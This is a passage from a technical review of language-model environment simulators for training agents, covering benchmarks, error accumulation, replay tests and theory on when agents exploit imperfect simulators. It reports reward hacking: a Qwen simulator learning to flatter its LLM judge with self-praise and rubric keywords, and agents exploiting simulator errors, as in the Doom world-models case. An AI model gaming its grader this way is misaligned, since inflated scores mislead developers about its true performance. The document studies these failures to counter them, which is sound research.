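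On ALFWorld, this training raised the success rate of a seven-billion-parameter model from 13.0% to 32.6% without any reward for completing tasks. When Yu and colleagues used a language-model judge that awarded partial credit, the rate fell to 3.6%. In one example, a judge gave full marks to a prediction that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1", although the prediction named none of those contents. Training the model to reproduce the exact wording of each observation also failed, with a success rate of 2.8%.

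The study also included a control, which most of this literature lacks. A second model trained on the same data for the same time but was rewarded only for well-formed output. It scored 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-Bench, barely above the untrained models, while the full method scored 32.6% and 38.8%. This is good evidence that learning to predict caused the improvement, rather than extra practice or tidier formatting.

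Yu and colleagues also had two annotators check whether each prediction contained all the information critical to the task, without knowing which model had written it. The share that passed rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench. By the training reward's standard, the final figures were 76% and 74%, so the reward was somewhat too lenient.

These accuracy figures measure less on τ²-Bench than they might appear to. Yu and colleagues replaced the values in each record with a description of its fields to stop the model from memorising the database. At the refund desk, the model would learn that a reservation record includes a purchase date and an insurance field, which should help the agent decide to look them up. It would not learn whether a particular customer has insurance, so it could still invent the record if a developer used it to write complete tool results.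 In addition, about 40% of the target observations are customer replies written by language models, because τ²-Bench simulates its customers.

The trained model is a better starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. After a second stage of training with task rewards, it reached 87.9% on ALFWorld and 43.7% on τ²-Bench, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for training with task rewards alone. Its prediction accuracy was measured before this second stage. The task reward doesn't score predictions, so the model could lose some of that accuracy while its agent scores continue to improve.

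Co-training reduces that risk by keeping the prediction loss active while the agent learns the task. Lu and colleagues used co-training to achieve the ALFWorld gains described in the previous section. ECHO (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar loss for terminal output and, according to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, roughly doubled performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *CoMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also develops a world model and an agent policy together. Xu and colleagues group it with methods that use a learned world model to look ahead and plan.

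### Rehearsing before acting

A model that can imitate its environment can rehearse a task before it acts on the real system. In Xu and colleagues' version, the agent runs several rehearsals with simulated tool results, marks each one as correct or incorrect, and suggests improvements. It then condenses the rehearsals into one recommendation, which it reads before its single real attempt. The rehearsals can run in parallel, independently of each other, or in sequence, with each attempt building on the earlier ones and their marks.

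The table shows the effect of two rehearsals. The EnvACE-trained agent makes the real attempt in every case, and only the model that writes the rehearsed tool results changes. Each score averages τ²-Bench and the multi-turn part of BFCL, so the 36.7% here is a different measurement from the τ²-Bench score of 36.7% above.

| Model that simulates the tools | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 36.7% | 36.7% |
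| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 36.8% | 34.9% |
| EnvACE-trained model | 40.9% | 38.5% |

Rehearsal with the untrained model also uses extra computation, but it doesn't improve performance when run in parallel and worsens it when run in sequence. The trained model therefore seems to write more useful rehearsals. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of more accurate simulation, though they don't compare the rehearsed outcomes with real ones.

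The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. These results come from single runs with more random sampling than in the main experiments. With the usual sampling and no rehearsal, the same agent scored 36.7% on τ²-Bench and 45.3% on multi-turn BFCL, an average of 41.0%. Two parallel rehearsals therefore did little more than make up for the more random sampling. Using more rehearsals looks more promising. Five in parallel reached 49.5% on multi-turn BFCL, and the τ²-Bench score rose to 40.6% as the number of rehearsals increased.

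Rehearsal also made the agent worse at one type of task. Part of BFCL tests what an agent does when the user has left out information that a tool needs. The agent scored 35.0% on these tasks without rehearsal and between 26.0% and 31.0% in the four rehearsal conditions. A likely reason is that a simulated conversation can supply the missing detail, so asking the user seems unnecessary.

The same thing could happen at the refund desk. Suppose the simulated booking system returns an insurance record that doesn't exist, and the simulated refund succeeds. The agent would probably mark the attempt as correct, since it is prompted to judge by the environment's feedback, which here is simulated. For the final recommendation, the model is then prompted to prefer actions that are "robust and verified in simulation". A careful agent would still look up the real reservation and find no insurance, but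 only after reading advice to grant the refund.

Rehearsal is safer when it leads the agent to check something. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the rules forbid. The rehearsal indicates that the agent lacks information needed for the change, so it looks up the reservation instead. Two other agents attempt the forbidden change. Xu and colleagues recommend that consequential uses still include real execution and verification.

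The Qwen Team's model looks ahead one step at a time, inside its ordinary reasoning. In an example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the agent has to configure a mail server, but the server rejects messages to a mailing list. Before warm-up, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, tried several variations, and ran out of time. After warm-up, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the route. It added the list's addresses to the table of valid recipients, and all the tests passed.

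The Qwen Team tested whether such predictions had improved in general by comparing them with the terminal's next output on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The predictions were right 69.9% of the time before warm-up and 78.3% after. These figures cover only the turns in which the model wrote an explicit prediction, so accuracy would also rise if the model became more selective about when to predict.

An error rate of about one in five matters more in a long rehearsal than in a single prediction. If each prediction independently had a 78.3% chance of being right, all five in a sequence would be right about 29% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and many would be harmless, but a developer should still expect longer rehearsals to drift further from reality. Models may also use simulation badly. The Qwen Team cites Qian and colleagues (2026), who found that current agents fail to use world models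 effectively as planning tools.

### Larger models and longer training

The benefits of EnvACE don't grow steadily with model size. On τ²-Bench, training added 4.9 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.6 for the 4-billion model and 6.7 for the 8-billion model. The 4-billion model's score on multi-turn BFCL fell from 37.3% to 29.6%. Xu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

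Training on real observations has been tried on somewhat larger models. Yu and colleagues found substantial gains on τ²-Bench for models with eight and 30 billion parameters, but an older seven-billion-parameter model had difficulty using its better predictions to make better decisions. The Qwen Team's warm-up worked on a model with 35 billion parameters. These results are hard to extrapolate to self-simulation. A larger model would probably start with more accurate replies, but it might also be better at finding false replies that satisfy a judge.

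The effect of longer training is just as uncertain. EnvACE's τ²-Bench score rose unevenly from 30.0% at step 50 to 36.7% at step 470, and the last checkpoint was the best. If the reward had reinforced any false replies, they had not yet visibly hurt the score. But task scores may show little sign of a growing problem. In the refund example from the previous section, the simulated success rates can rise a long way before the agent starts to prefer the wrong action. A developer who extends training could give every checkpoint the same set of recorded tool calls and compare its replies with the real results. This would reveal drift in the simulator even while the agent's scores were improving.

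## Measuring how faithfully a model simulates an environment

An agent's scores can rise while its simulator gets facts wrong, so a developer has to test the simulator directly. The test compares its predictions with what the real system did:

1. Run agents on the real system or a sandboxed copy. Record the state before each action, the action, the visible reply and the state afterwards.
2. Give the simulator the recorded situation and action, and have it predict the reply and any change of state.
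3. Score the reply and the state separately.
4. Let an agent complete whole tasks inside the simulator, then replay its actions on the real system.

At the refund desk, a cancellation might return the message "Reservation cancelled" and change the stored values for the reservation's status, the refund owed and the time of cancellation. The agent sees only the message, but later lookups depend on the stored values.

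The recordings should include the mistakes that a half-trained agent makes. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator of science tasks only on recordings of GPT-4o. They then ran the weaker GPT-4o-mini in the simulator and replayed its actions in the real environment. The replays succeeded 49% as often as GPT-4o-mini did when it worked there directly. Training the simulator on the same amount of data from four different agents raised this figure to 81%. The underlying success rates were low (6% and 10%), so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a test set recorded only from competent agents could easily miss this kind of weakness.

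### Right replies, wrong records

*EnvSimBench* carries out the first three steps with exact scoring. It ran GPT-4o-mini as an agent in coded environments from EnvScaler and used a Python program to record the true result of every tool call. It then selected 400 calls from 167 environments. Of these calls, 20 fail, 80 succeed without changing anything, 50 change one or two stored values, 200 change three to six, and 50 change seven to twelve.

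For each call, the simulator receives the complete state s, the action a and the tool's source code. It predicts a reply ô and a list of edits Δ̂, which a program applies to s. If o and s′ are the true reply and the true new state, the two scores are

Feedback Match = 1 if ô = o, otherwise 0

Config Match = 1 if Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′, otherwise 0

The main results are for models in non-thinking mode, where they answer without reasoning first. The last column comes from a supplementary test with reasoning switched on.

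| Model | Reply correct, state unchanged | State correct, state unchanged | Reply correct, state changed | State correct, state changed | State correct, state changed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 100% | 68.7% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83% | 100% | 64.3% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 100% | 75.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 100% | 72.7% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
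| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 99% | 12.0% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68% | 99% | 21.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 77% | 100% | 81.7% | 21.3% | 22.0% |

The models almost never predict a change when nothing should change, but when something should change, they get the new state right only 10% to 23% of the time. Reasoning helped DeepSeek considerably and the others very little. The overall Config Match scores, between 32.5% and 42.3%, look better than they are, because a simulator that always predicted "no change" would score 25%.

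Accuracy falls steeply as more values change. It is 36% to 72% for one change, 8% to 28% for two, and at most 4% for five. It recovers somewhat for calls with seven or more changes, because many of them repeat one simple edit, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. A larger set of 1,300 samples shows the same pattern, with accuracy of 53% to 81% for one change and 1% to 6% for five.

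Some of these failures are unavoidable under exact matching. For example, one call that verifies a one-time password changes five values, including a timestamp that no simulator could work out from the information it had. Qwen3.5 identified all five, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off, so the whole prediction counted as wrong. Values of this kind appear in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they don't explain most of those failures.

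One common error is to leave out a side effect. When a failed prediction should have added new items to the state, such as a log entry for returned equipment, the models omitted them in 68% to 79% of cases. Another is to apply a rule that the tool doesn't have. Four models rejected three valid wildlife observations, and three of the models did so because they treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid, although nothing in the code supported this. This kind of error could be especially harmful at the refund desk. The real booking software lets an agent cancel a ticket against the airline's policy, but a model drawing on how airlines usually work might simulate a refusal. The agent would then learn that it doesn't need to check the policy, because the software appears to check it.

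The visible reply often gives no sign that the state is wrong. For DeepSeek, GLM, GPT and Gemini, *EnvSimBench* reports that 50% to 64% of state errors on samples with three or more changes came with a correct reply. Its breakdown by number of changes implies higher shares for samples with three to six changes, from 61% to 79% depending on the model. For example, the simulated booking system might confirm a cancellation without recording the refund. Neither the agent nor a judge that reads only the conversation has reason to suspect an error. If a later lookup shows no refund, the agent might reasonably issue another one.

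Claude and MiniMax scored low on replies mainly because they tended to return a bare message, such as "Security not found", where the real tool returned a structured record containing that message. A developer can fix this with a formatting rule, so Config Match is the better basis for comparing models.

The benchmark is easier than real simulation in one respect, because the model gets the true state and the tool's code before each prediction. A simulator like Tang and colleagues' has only the conversation so far and the tools' names and parameters, and it must also keep track of what it has already made up.

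### Grading replies that have no single correct wording

Exact matching makes little sense for a page of search results. AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen Team introduced with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, therefore uses a language-model judge. It contains 2,170 steps from real runs in seven types of environment: tool servers, web search, terminals, software repair, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The judge reads the simulator's prediction next to the real observation and gives it one to five points on each of five dimensions:

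- **Format:** whether the output follows the environment's conventions, such as a terminal's prompt.
- **Factuality:** whether file contents, search results and returned values are correct.
- **Consistency:** whether the output agrees with itself and with earlier steps.
- **Realism:** whether it behaves like the real environment in style and in plausible values.
- **Quality:** whether it is complete without being too long.

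The judge also applies different standards to different content. The result of a calculation must match exactly, but a timestamp or the version of software installed before the run began only has to be plausible. This avoids the problem of the 34-second error.

The final score is the average of the five dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best simulator, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model, averages 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Search is the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.82, compared with 70.10 for tool servers and 68.49 for software repair. Nothing in the conversation determines what a search engine will find, whereas a terminal's output follows largely from its files and the command.

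Newer general-purpose models do not seem to be getting better quickly at simulating environments. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the seven environments. With the benchmark's standard prompt, it averaged 59.7, compared with 57.9 for GPT-5.4 on the same four.

The Qwen Team compared GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. All three ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. Because the judges come from different companies, self-preference is unlikely to decide the order. But Gemini consistently gave higher scores than GPT-5.2, so the benchmark is better for choosing between simulators than for deciding whether one is good enough, and a score of 58.71 does not mean that 58.71% of predictions are right.

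AgentWorldBench also scores only what the agent would see. A simulator that confirms a cancellation but fails to record the refund could get full marks for that step. Every prediction starts from a real history, so the benchmark doesn't test how a simulator's earlier mistakes affect its later predictions.

### How errors add up

If a model simulates each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, a run of n steps is free of errors with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, about 74% of 30-step runs are free of errors (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). At 97%, the share falls to 40%. For 90% of 30-step runs to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.65% of the time.

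Differences this small are hard to measure. If a simulator predicts 100 recorded steps without a mistake, a developer can be 95% confident only that its accuracy is at least about 97%. Showing with the same confidence that accuracy is at least 99% takes about 300 correct predictions in a row. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about long conversations from a spot check of a few dozen tool calls.

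The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but it often doesn't. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in the words of a reply over several passes and not strictly from left to right. Between the first five turns and the turns after the 25th, the share of turns that passed an automatic check of the state fell from 96.8% to 91.7% for diffusion models and from 96.1% to 89.4% for ordinary ones. The formula predicts that 38% of 30-turn runs would contain no failure at the diffusion models' early rate, but only 7% at their late rate. The true figure should lie between the two, so a test of early turns alone would be too optimistic.

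Errors also come in clusters. In Deshpande's study, one simulated tool error tended to set off a series of further errors. For the same average accuracy, clustering leaves more runs free of errors. Suppose nine runs in ten are perfect and the tenth gets only 70% of its steps right. The average is still 97% per step, but 90% of runs are free of errors, where the formula predicts 40%. The remaining runs contain more errors and probably involve the same few tools or situations, so it is worth recording which runs fail as well as the average accuracy.

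Whether an error matters depends on how it affects later predictions. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a false statement to the starting state of a simulated company and measured the effect up to ten steps later. In a simulator that fed each predicted state into the next prediction, an invented cash loss of $5,000 a week lowered accuracy by 8 to 14 points on a 100-point scale at every step measured. A false statement about something the score didn't cover had almost no effect.

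Late steps may also be inherently harder to predict, which could look like accumulating error. Wang and colleagues separate the two effects by having the simulator predict the same observation from different starting points, ranging from one to ten steps earlier. One simulator that fed its own predictions back in scored 92.5 from one step away and 70.3 from ten. Since the targets are the same, their difficulty cannot explain the decline.

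### Replaying simulated runs in the real environment

A more direct test is whether the agent's simulated successes were real. Li and colleagues had agents attempt tasks in the real environment and again in a simulator, then replayed the simulated actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is

consistency ratio = success rate on replay / success rate when working in the real environment

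A ratio near 1 means that planning against the simulator reduced the agent's performance only slightly. The table shows results for a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter simulator, averaged over seven agents.

| Environment | Exact single-step predictions | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
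| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

A developer relying on the single-step scores would have misjudged the last two environments. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, so many of the inexact predictions were harmless. WebShop has a higher single-step score but transfers much worse, mainly because the simulator generates search results that don't match the shop's real products.

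The ratio can miss false successes because it leaves out the success rate inside the simulator. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini solved every task in simulation, but only 69% of those runs succeeded on replay. Long and colleagues report a much larger gap with a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol simulating ALFWorld, where an agent succeeded in 97% of tasks in simulation and 3% on replay. In one example, the agent used the command "put", which ALFWorld does not support. The simulator accepted it, described the object as moved, and stayed consistent with that mistake afterwards. Since most ALFWorld tasks end with putting an object somewhere, an error of this kind could make nearly every run fail on replay.

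It makes sense to report three success rates: in simulation, when the actions from simulation are replayed in the real environment, and when the agent works in the real environment from the start. A large gap between the first two suggests that the simulator is too permissive.

Replay somewhat underrates the agent, because the agent cannot react when the real system behaves differently from the simulated one. An agent that saw "put" fail, for example, might have tried "move". Replay is therefore a better test of the simulator than of the agent. It also works only for tools. A developer can rerun tool calls on a copy of the booking database, but there is no real customer with whom to rerun a simulated conversation.

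### When fidelity becomes a training reward

These scores become less reliable once a developer trains a simulator to raise them. The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to raise its score by praising its own predictions and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.

The small objective component in the Qwen Team's reward may not stop flattering predictions from outscoring correct ones. The judge's five scores add up to at most 25 points. Where a coded check is available, it gives 25 points for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose the team's nine-to-one ratio of judge to check acts as a weight on each prediction. A flattering prediction that gets full marks from the judge but fails the check then earns 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. A correct prediction that the judge gives 20 points earns 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 20.5. The check narrows the flattering prediction's lead from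 5 points to 2, so preventing flattery still depends largely on the exact-match rule in the judge's instructions. The team also passed the judge only the text inside designated tags, so that praise in the simulator's reasoning could not influence the score.

The team tried two other rewards, and both worked worse. One had the judge decide whether a new prediction or one from the untrained model was closer to the real observation. Learning was slow because the judge's choice became unstable when both predictions were plausible. The other asked the judge whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely improved the simulator, apparently because the judge rejected too many good predictions. The judge has nothing to detect when a prediction is identical to the real output, so its verdict in those cases is random.

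The Qwen Team trained its simulators with the same five-part rubric that AgentWorldBench uses to score them. GPT-5.4 had no such training, so the simulators' lead of less than half a point over it could easily reflect a better fit to the rubric. The gains over the team's own starting models, 8.7 points for the smaller model and 4.0 for the larger one, are harder to dismiss, and the team reports that separate rule-based tests support them. A developer who trains a simulator should keep at least one test out of the reward, preferably one that runs code, such as Config Match or replay.

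Human ratings can miss similar problems. Four specialists rated 100 predictions from Deshpande's diffusion simulator at 4.75 out of 5 for realism and 4.25 for correctness, so the simulator was evidently better at making predictions look real than at making them correct.

### Making a simulator more accurate

The simulator can keep explicit records of its state in a file or database outside the model. At the refund desk, the model would propose an edit such as "status: cancelled", a program would apply it, and the next lookup would read the stored record.

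Long and colleagues built Trace2Env, a system of this kind. It uses recorded runs to compile a reference work that lists the available actions, the values that can change, real examples and inferred rules. During a simulated task, the model consults this material and proposes a reply and changes to the state. A program checks the changes before saving them. In ALFWorld, success on replay rose from 3% to 85%, while success in simulation fell from 97% to 88% because the system rejected more invalid actions. In SciWorld, success on replay rose from 45% to 60%.

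The replay test compared the complete system only with a plain prompt, so it doesn't show how much the stored state contributed. On single-step predictions, most of the benefit came from the reference material. The plain prompt averaged 69.5 points, the state-keeping program alone 70.8, the reference material alone 74.4, and both together 75.9. Stored state should matter more over many steps, but this has not been shown separately.

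Wang and colleagues also have their model write only the changes, which a program then applies, so unchanged facts cannot get lost in copying. Compared with rewriting the whole state each time, this raised accuracy on a set of science tasks from 0.499 to 0.556 for a small model and from 0.597 to 0.625 for GPT-5.2. Their full method reduced the average damage caused by the invented cash loss from 11.1 points to 1.7, but it predicts several steps at once and needs to know all the actions in advance. An agent in training chooses each action after reading the last reply, so a developer could have the model write only the changes but could not use the whole method.

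A simulator's prompt can include the tool's source code, which specifies the rules the real system enforces and the values an action should change. Every model in the *EnvSimBench* table had the code and still got most state changes wrong, and the benchmark includes no comparison without it. Supplying the code is reasonable when the tool can't run, perhaps because it depends on a private database. Otherwise, running the tool is better than asking a model to imitate it.

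**Real starting data.** In the WebShop experiment, Li and colleagues began some simulated runs with real search results. In these runs, the GPT-4o agent's consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The Qwen Team also concluded that training in simulation depends on a detailed initial state. For the refund desk, a developer could begin each conversation with a complete, anonymised reservation record. The simulator would then not need to invent the purchase date or the insurance, although it could still contradict them later.

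Fine-tuning on real transitions can make a model much more accurate in a simple environment. In ALFWorld, the best model that Li and colleagues tested without fine-tuning predicted 65% of steps exactly, or 77% with three examples in the prompt. Their fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model reached 99.9%. Accuracy in the three structured environments levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs. It kept improving up to about 70,000 runs in WebShop, and was still improving at 160,000 in a collection of varied software tools.

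Training has helped less with tools that the simulator has never seen. *EnvSimBench* trained a four-billion-parameter model on 6,230 transitions from other environments. The model got 27% of state changes right, compared with 23% for the best of the much larger models. A version trained only on calls that change the state got 31% of those changes right, but never gave the correct reply when a call failed or changed nothing. In a smaller experiment, adding written reasoning to the training examples lowered overall Config Match from 35.0% to 30.3%.

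Even the specialised model was right only 2% of the time when a call changed five values, compared with 80% when it changed one. A developer could therefore let a trained simulator handle lookups and simple updates, and write real code for the few operations that change many records.

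## Limiting how far the agent optimises inside an imperfect simulator

Even a carefully tested simulator has some errors, and an agent that trains in it for long enough may learn to exploit them. The best-known example, which predates language-model agents, comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small neural network to play a level of the video game Doom without letting it practise in the real game. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a second network on the recordings to predict what would appear next and whether the player would die. The first network then practised entirely inside those predictions.

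In this level, monsters shoot fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the player learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some games, and to make fireballs go out as they began to form. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this behaviour to the simulator's errors in situations far from its recordings, and to the player's access to the simulator's internal state, which made those errors easier to find. Fan and colleagues' search agent has similar access, because one model writes both the queries and the results in a single pass.

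Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator more random. A temperature setting controls how widely its predictions vary:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that acts at random survives for 210 steps in the real game, so the two best players in simulation did worse than random in reality. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, the simulated monsters never fire at temperature 0.10, whatever the player does. That row therefore reflects the lack of danger in the simulation more than any trick the player learned. At 1.15 the tricks became unreliable and the player learned to dodge. At 1.30 the simulation was so hard that the player learned less, although its real scores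 varied less from game to game.

Language models also have a temperature setting, but raising it would help with only part of the refund desk simulation. More variation in customers' replies, or in when the booking system times out, could make an exploit less reliable. A customer's insurance status has one correct value, so more random sampling would only make the simulator's outputs about it inconsistent more often.

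### When the simulator ranks two policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the Doom problem into a definition. Let J_T(π) be the expected reward of policy π when the environment follows dynamics T. The real dynamics T and the simulated dynamics T′ are exploitable if the agent's possible policies include two, π and π′, for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

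In the earlier refund calculation, the two options, checking eligibility and refunding immediately, became such a pair. The definition concerns only how the scores rank, not their size.

Average accuracy cannot rule out such a pair, because it depends on which situations the test contains. If 99% of the recorded tool calls are lookups, a simulator can score 99% while getting every cancellation wrong. An agent that learns to cancel more often will then encounter that error more often.

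The size of a simulator's error also doesn't reliably predict how well it ranks policies. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, across all situations and actions. The paper gives small examples in which the highest possible score is 10. With δ = 0.64, the simulator and reality ranked two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of 4.35. With δ = 0.81, the largest such margin was 0.66. A third simulator, with δ = 0.14, mixed the true dynamics with random jumps and still ranked all the tested policies correctly.

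Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* for agents that choose between candidate programs. A simulator trained to predict each program's output can rank the worse program higher in every case. They instead train a model on real results to choose the better of two programs directly.

The theorems in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* show how hard it is to avoid pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. They exclude two uninteresting cases, one where all policies score the same in the simulator or in reality, and one where the ranking of policies is identical in both.

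Non-stationary policies can act differently at each time step. If the agent may use any of them, every remaining simulator is exploitable. To see why, suppose policy π performs better than π′ in reality, but the two score equally in the simulator. Some third policy must score differently in the simulator. If it scores higher, mixing a little of it into π′ makes π′ outscore π in the simulator, while π still performs better in reality as long as the change is small enough. If the third policy scores lower, mixing a little of it into π has the same effect.

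**Open policy sets** contain every sufficiently small change to some policy, such as shifting a little probability from one action to another. The proof compares the gradients of the real and simulated scores. If they point in different directions anywhere in the set, some small change raises one score and lowers the other, so the simulator ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order. If they point the same way everywhere, the two rankings are identical. The result still holds if the developer allows only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

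These proofs assume finitely many states and an agent that sees the whole state. A language model also has far fewer weights than there are possible conversations, so the policies it can represent may not include an open set. But the gradient argument can be applied to the weights. Some pair will be wrongly ranked unless the real and simulated gradients agree in direction throughout training, and such agreement seems very unlikely with an imperfect simulator.

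**Finite policy sets** don't guarantee that a safe imperfect simulator exists either. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that a safe imperfect version exists for almost any finite set of policies. That version can, for example, treat two unequal policies as tied, but it never reverses their order. The corresponding claim for simulators is false. In a counterexample with two states and three policies, every possible simulator ranks the policies the same way. None of these simulators is exploitable, but the guarantee fails because it requires a safe simulator with a different ranking. Which finite sets allow one is an open question. A developer choosing between five saved checkpoints can avoid the issue by running all five in the real environment.

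### How exploitation relates to reward hacking

Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Suppose a policy of refunding at once scores higher in the simulator, but a policy of checking first scores higher in reality. A false reward can produce the same error in the real booking system. For each combination of situation and action, this reward equals the number of times the refunding policy reaches it minus the number of times the checking policy does, with later visits counting for less. The refunding policy scores higher under this reward by construction, so the true ranking is reversed, as it was in the simulator.

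A perfect simulator would prevent model exploitation but would not fix a judge that rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a judge gives a point for every apology when it should give one for every question. An agent that only apologises then outscores one that only asks questions. What the simulated booking system returns affects neither score, so an error in the simulator could not have caused the wrong ranking.

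### How far ahead a simulator can be trusted

A designer might not mind if a simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order when they are almost equally good. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore calls a simulator ε-exploitable only if one policy scores more than ε higher than another in the simulator but more than ε lower in reality. Whether this can happen depends on how far a policy's simulated score can differ from its real score, which the simulation lemma bounds.

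The lemma assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. Let ε_R be the largest error in a step's expected reward, and let ε_T be the largest total difference between the real and simulated probabilities of the next state. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original result for the real value V and simulated value V̂ of any policy:

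|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

They replace it with a bound that no general result can improve:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The δ defined above is ε_T/2. With correct rewards, δ = 10% and γ = 0.99, the old bound on the error is 990, although no policy can score more than 100. The new bound is about 91. The old proof keeps adding errors even after the simulated and real runs have nothing left in common, while the new one accounts for their remaining overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy in the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound.

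The safe horizon follows in a few lines. Call the new bound B. If the simulator and reality disagree about two policies by more than ε each, the errors in the two policies' scores must add up to more than 2ε. Neither error can exceed B, so B must be larger than ε. If B is at most ε, no such pair exists. Solving B = ε for the effective horizon gives

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

According to the theorem, if rewards are between 0 and 1, no set of policies is ε-exploitable when 1/(1 − γ) ≤ H(ε, δ), and this bound is tight.

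| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.0 steps | 3.7 steps |
| 10% | 4.2 steps | 1.6 steps |

For ε = 1 the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. That tolerance is too loose to be useful at the refund desk, where a whole conversation earns at most 1, so no two policies can differ in value by more than that. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, the same overlap argument limits the error to 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ after n steps. A tolerance of 0.1 then allows at most 10 steps at δ = 1% and only one at δ = 10%.

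Current language simulators probably can't meet even these conditions, because δ is the worst error in any situation. The simulated ALFWorld that accepted the unsupported command "put" was completely wrong about that action, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε. The theorem is more useful as a guide to the trade-off between horizon and error. A simpler sufficient condition is an effective horizon below √(ε/δ), under which doubling the horizon requires cutting the worst error to a quarter. The guarantee is also cautious. In the paper's four worked examples, its bounds on disagreement ranged from 5.6 to 8.8, while the actual disagreements ranged from 0 to 4.35.

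### What decides whether training finds the error

The theorems prove that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but training might never move from the better policy to the worse one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that knowing a reward is hackable is not enough to predict whether the policy it produces will be good or bad. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between measured and true reward from the gap that training actually encounters, which depends on the search method and its budget.

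For a single small update, the answer depends on the angle between two gradients. Training moves the weights along the simulated gradient ∇Ĵ. If the step has size η, the real score changes by about

η ∇J · ∇Ĵ

The real score falls only if the angle between the gradients is more than 90 degrees. A simulator can therefore be exploitable and still improve the agent for a long time. But the angle can widen as the agent changes and reaches situations where the simulator is less accurate.

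The agent also has to try an exploit before training can reinforce it. If the agent almost never asks for an insurance record twice, an error that appears only on the second request will have little effect. The error has to be consistent too, because the agent can't learn to exploit a false record that appears at random in one lookup out of fifty.

An error in the simulator's rewards can do harm without reversing any ranking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output can slow training if its measured reward is above the agent's current average, even when the best output scores higher. Suppose a new agent averages 0.30 in simulation, immediate refunds score 0.50 and checking scores 0.55. The simulator ranks the two correctly, but the agent may first learn to refund immediately and then take a long time to switch to checking.

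### Rollout length, disagreement and distance

**Shorter rollouts** give errors less time to build up. A common method starts from a point in a recorded real run and simulates only a few steps. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared different rollout lengths on text-adventure games. A teacher model with records of earlier attempts in its prompt chose actions, and a student learned to make the same choices without the records. On one game, the student kept 19.2% of the teacher's advantage when the teacher played up to 100 steps in a simulated game, 68.1% with a single simulated reply, and 86.7% with no simulated replies.

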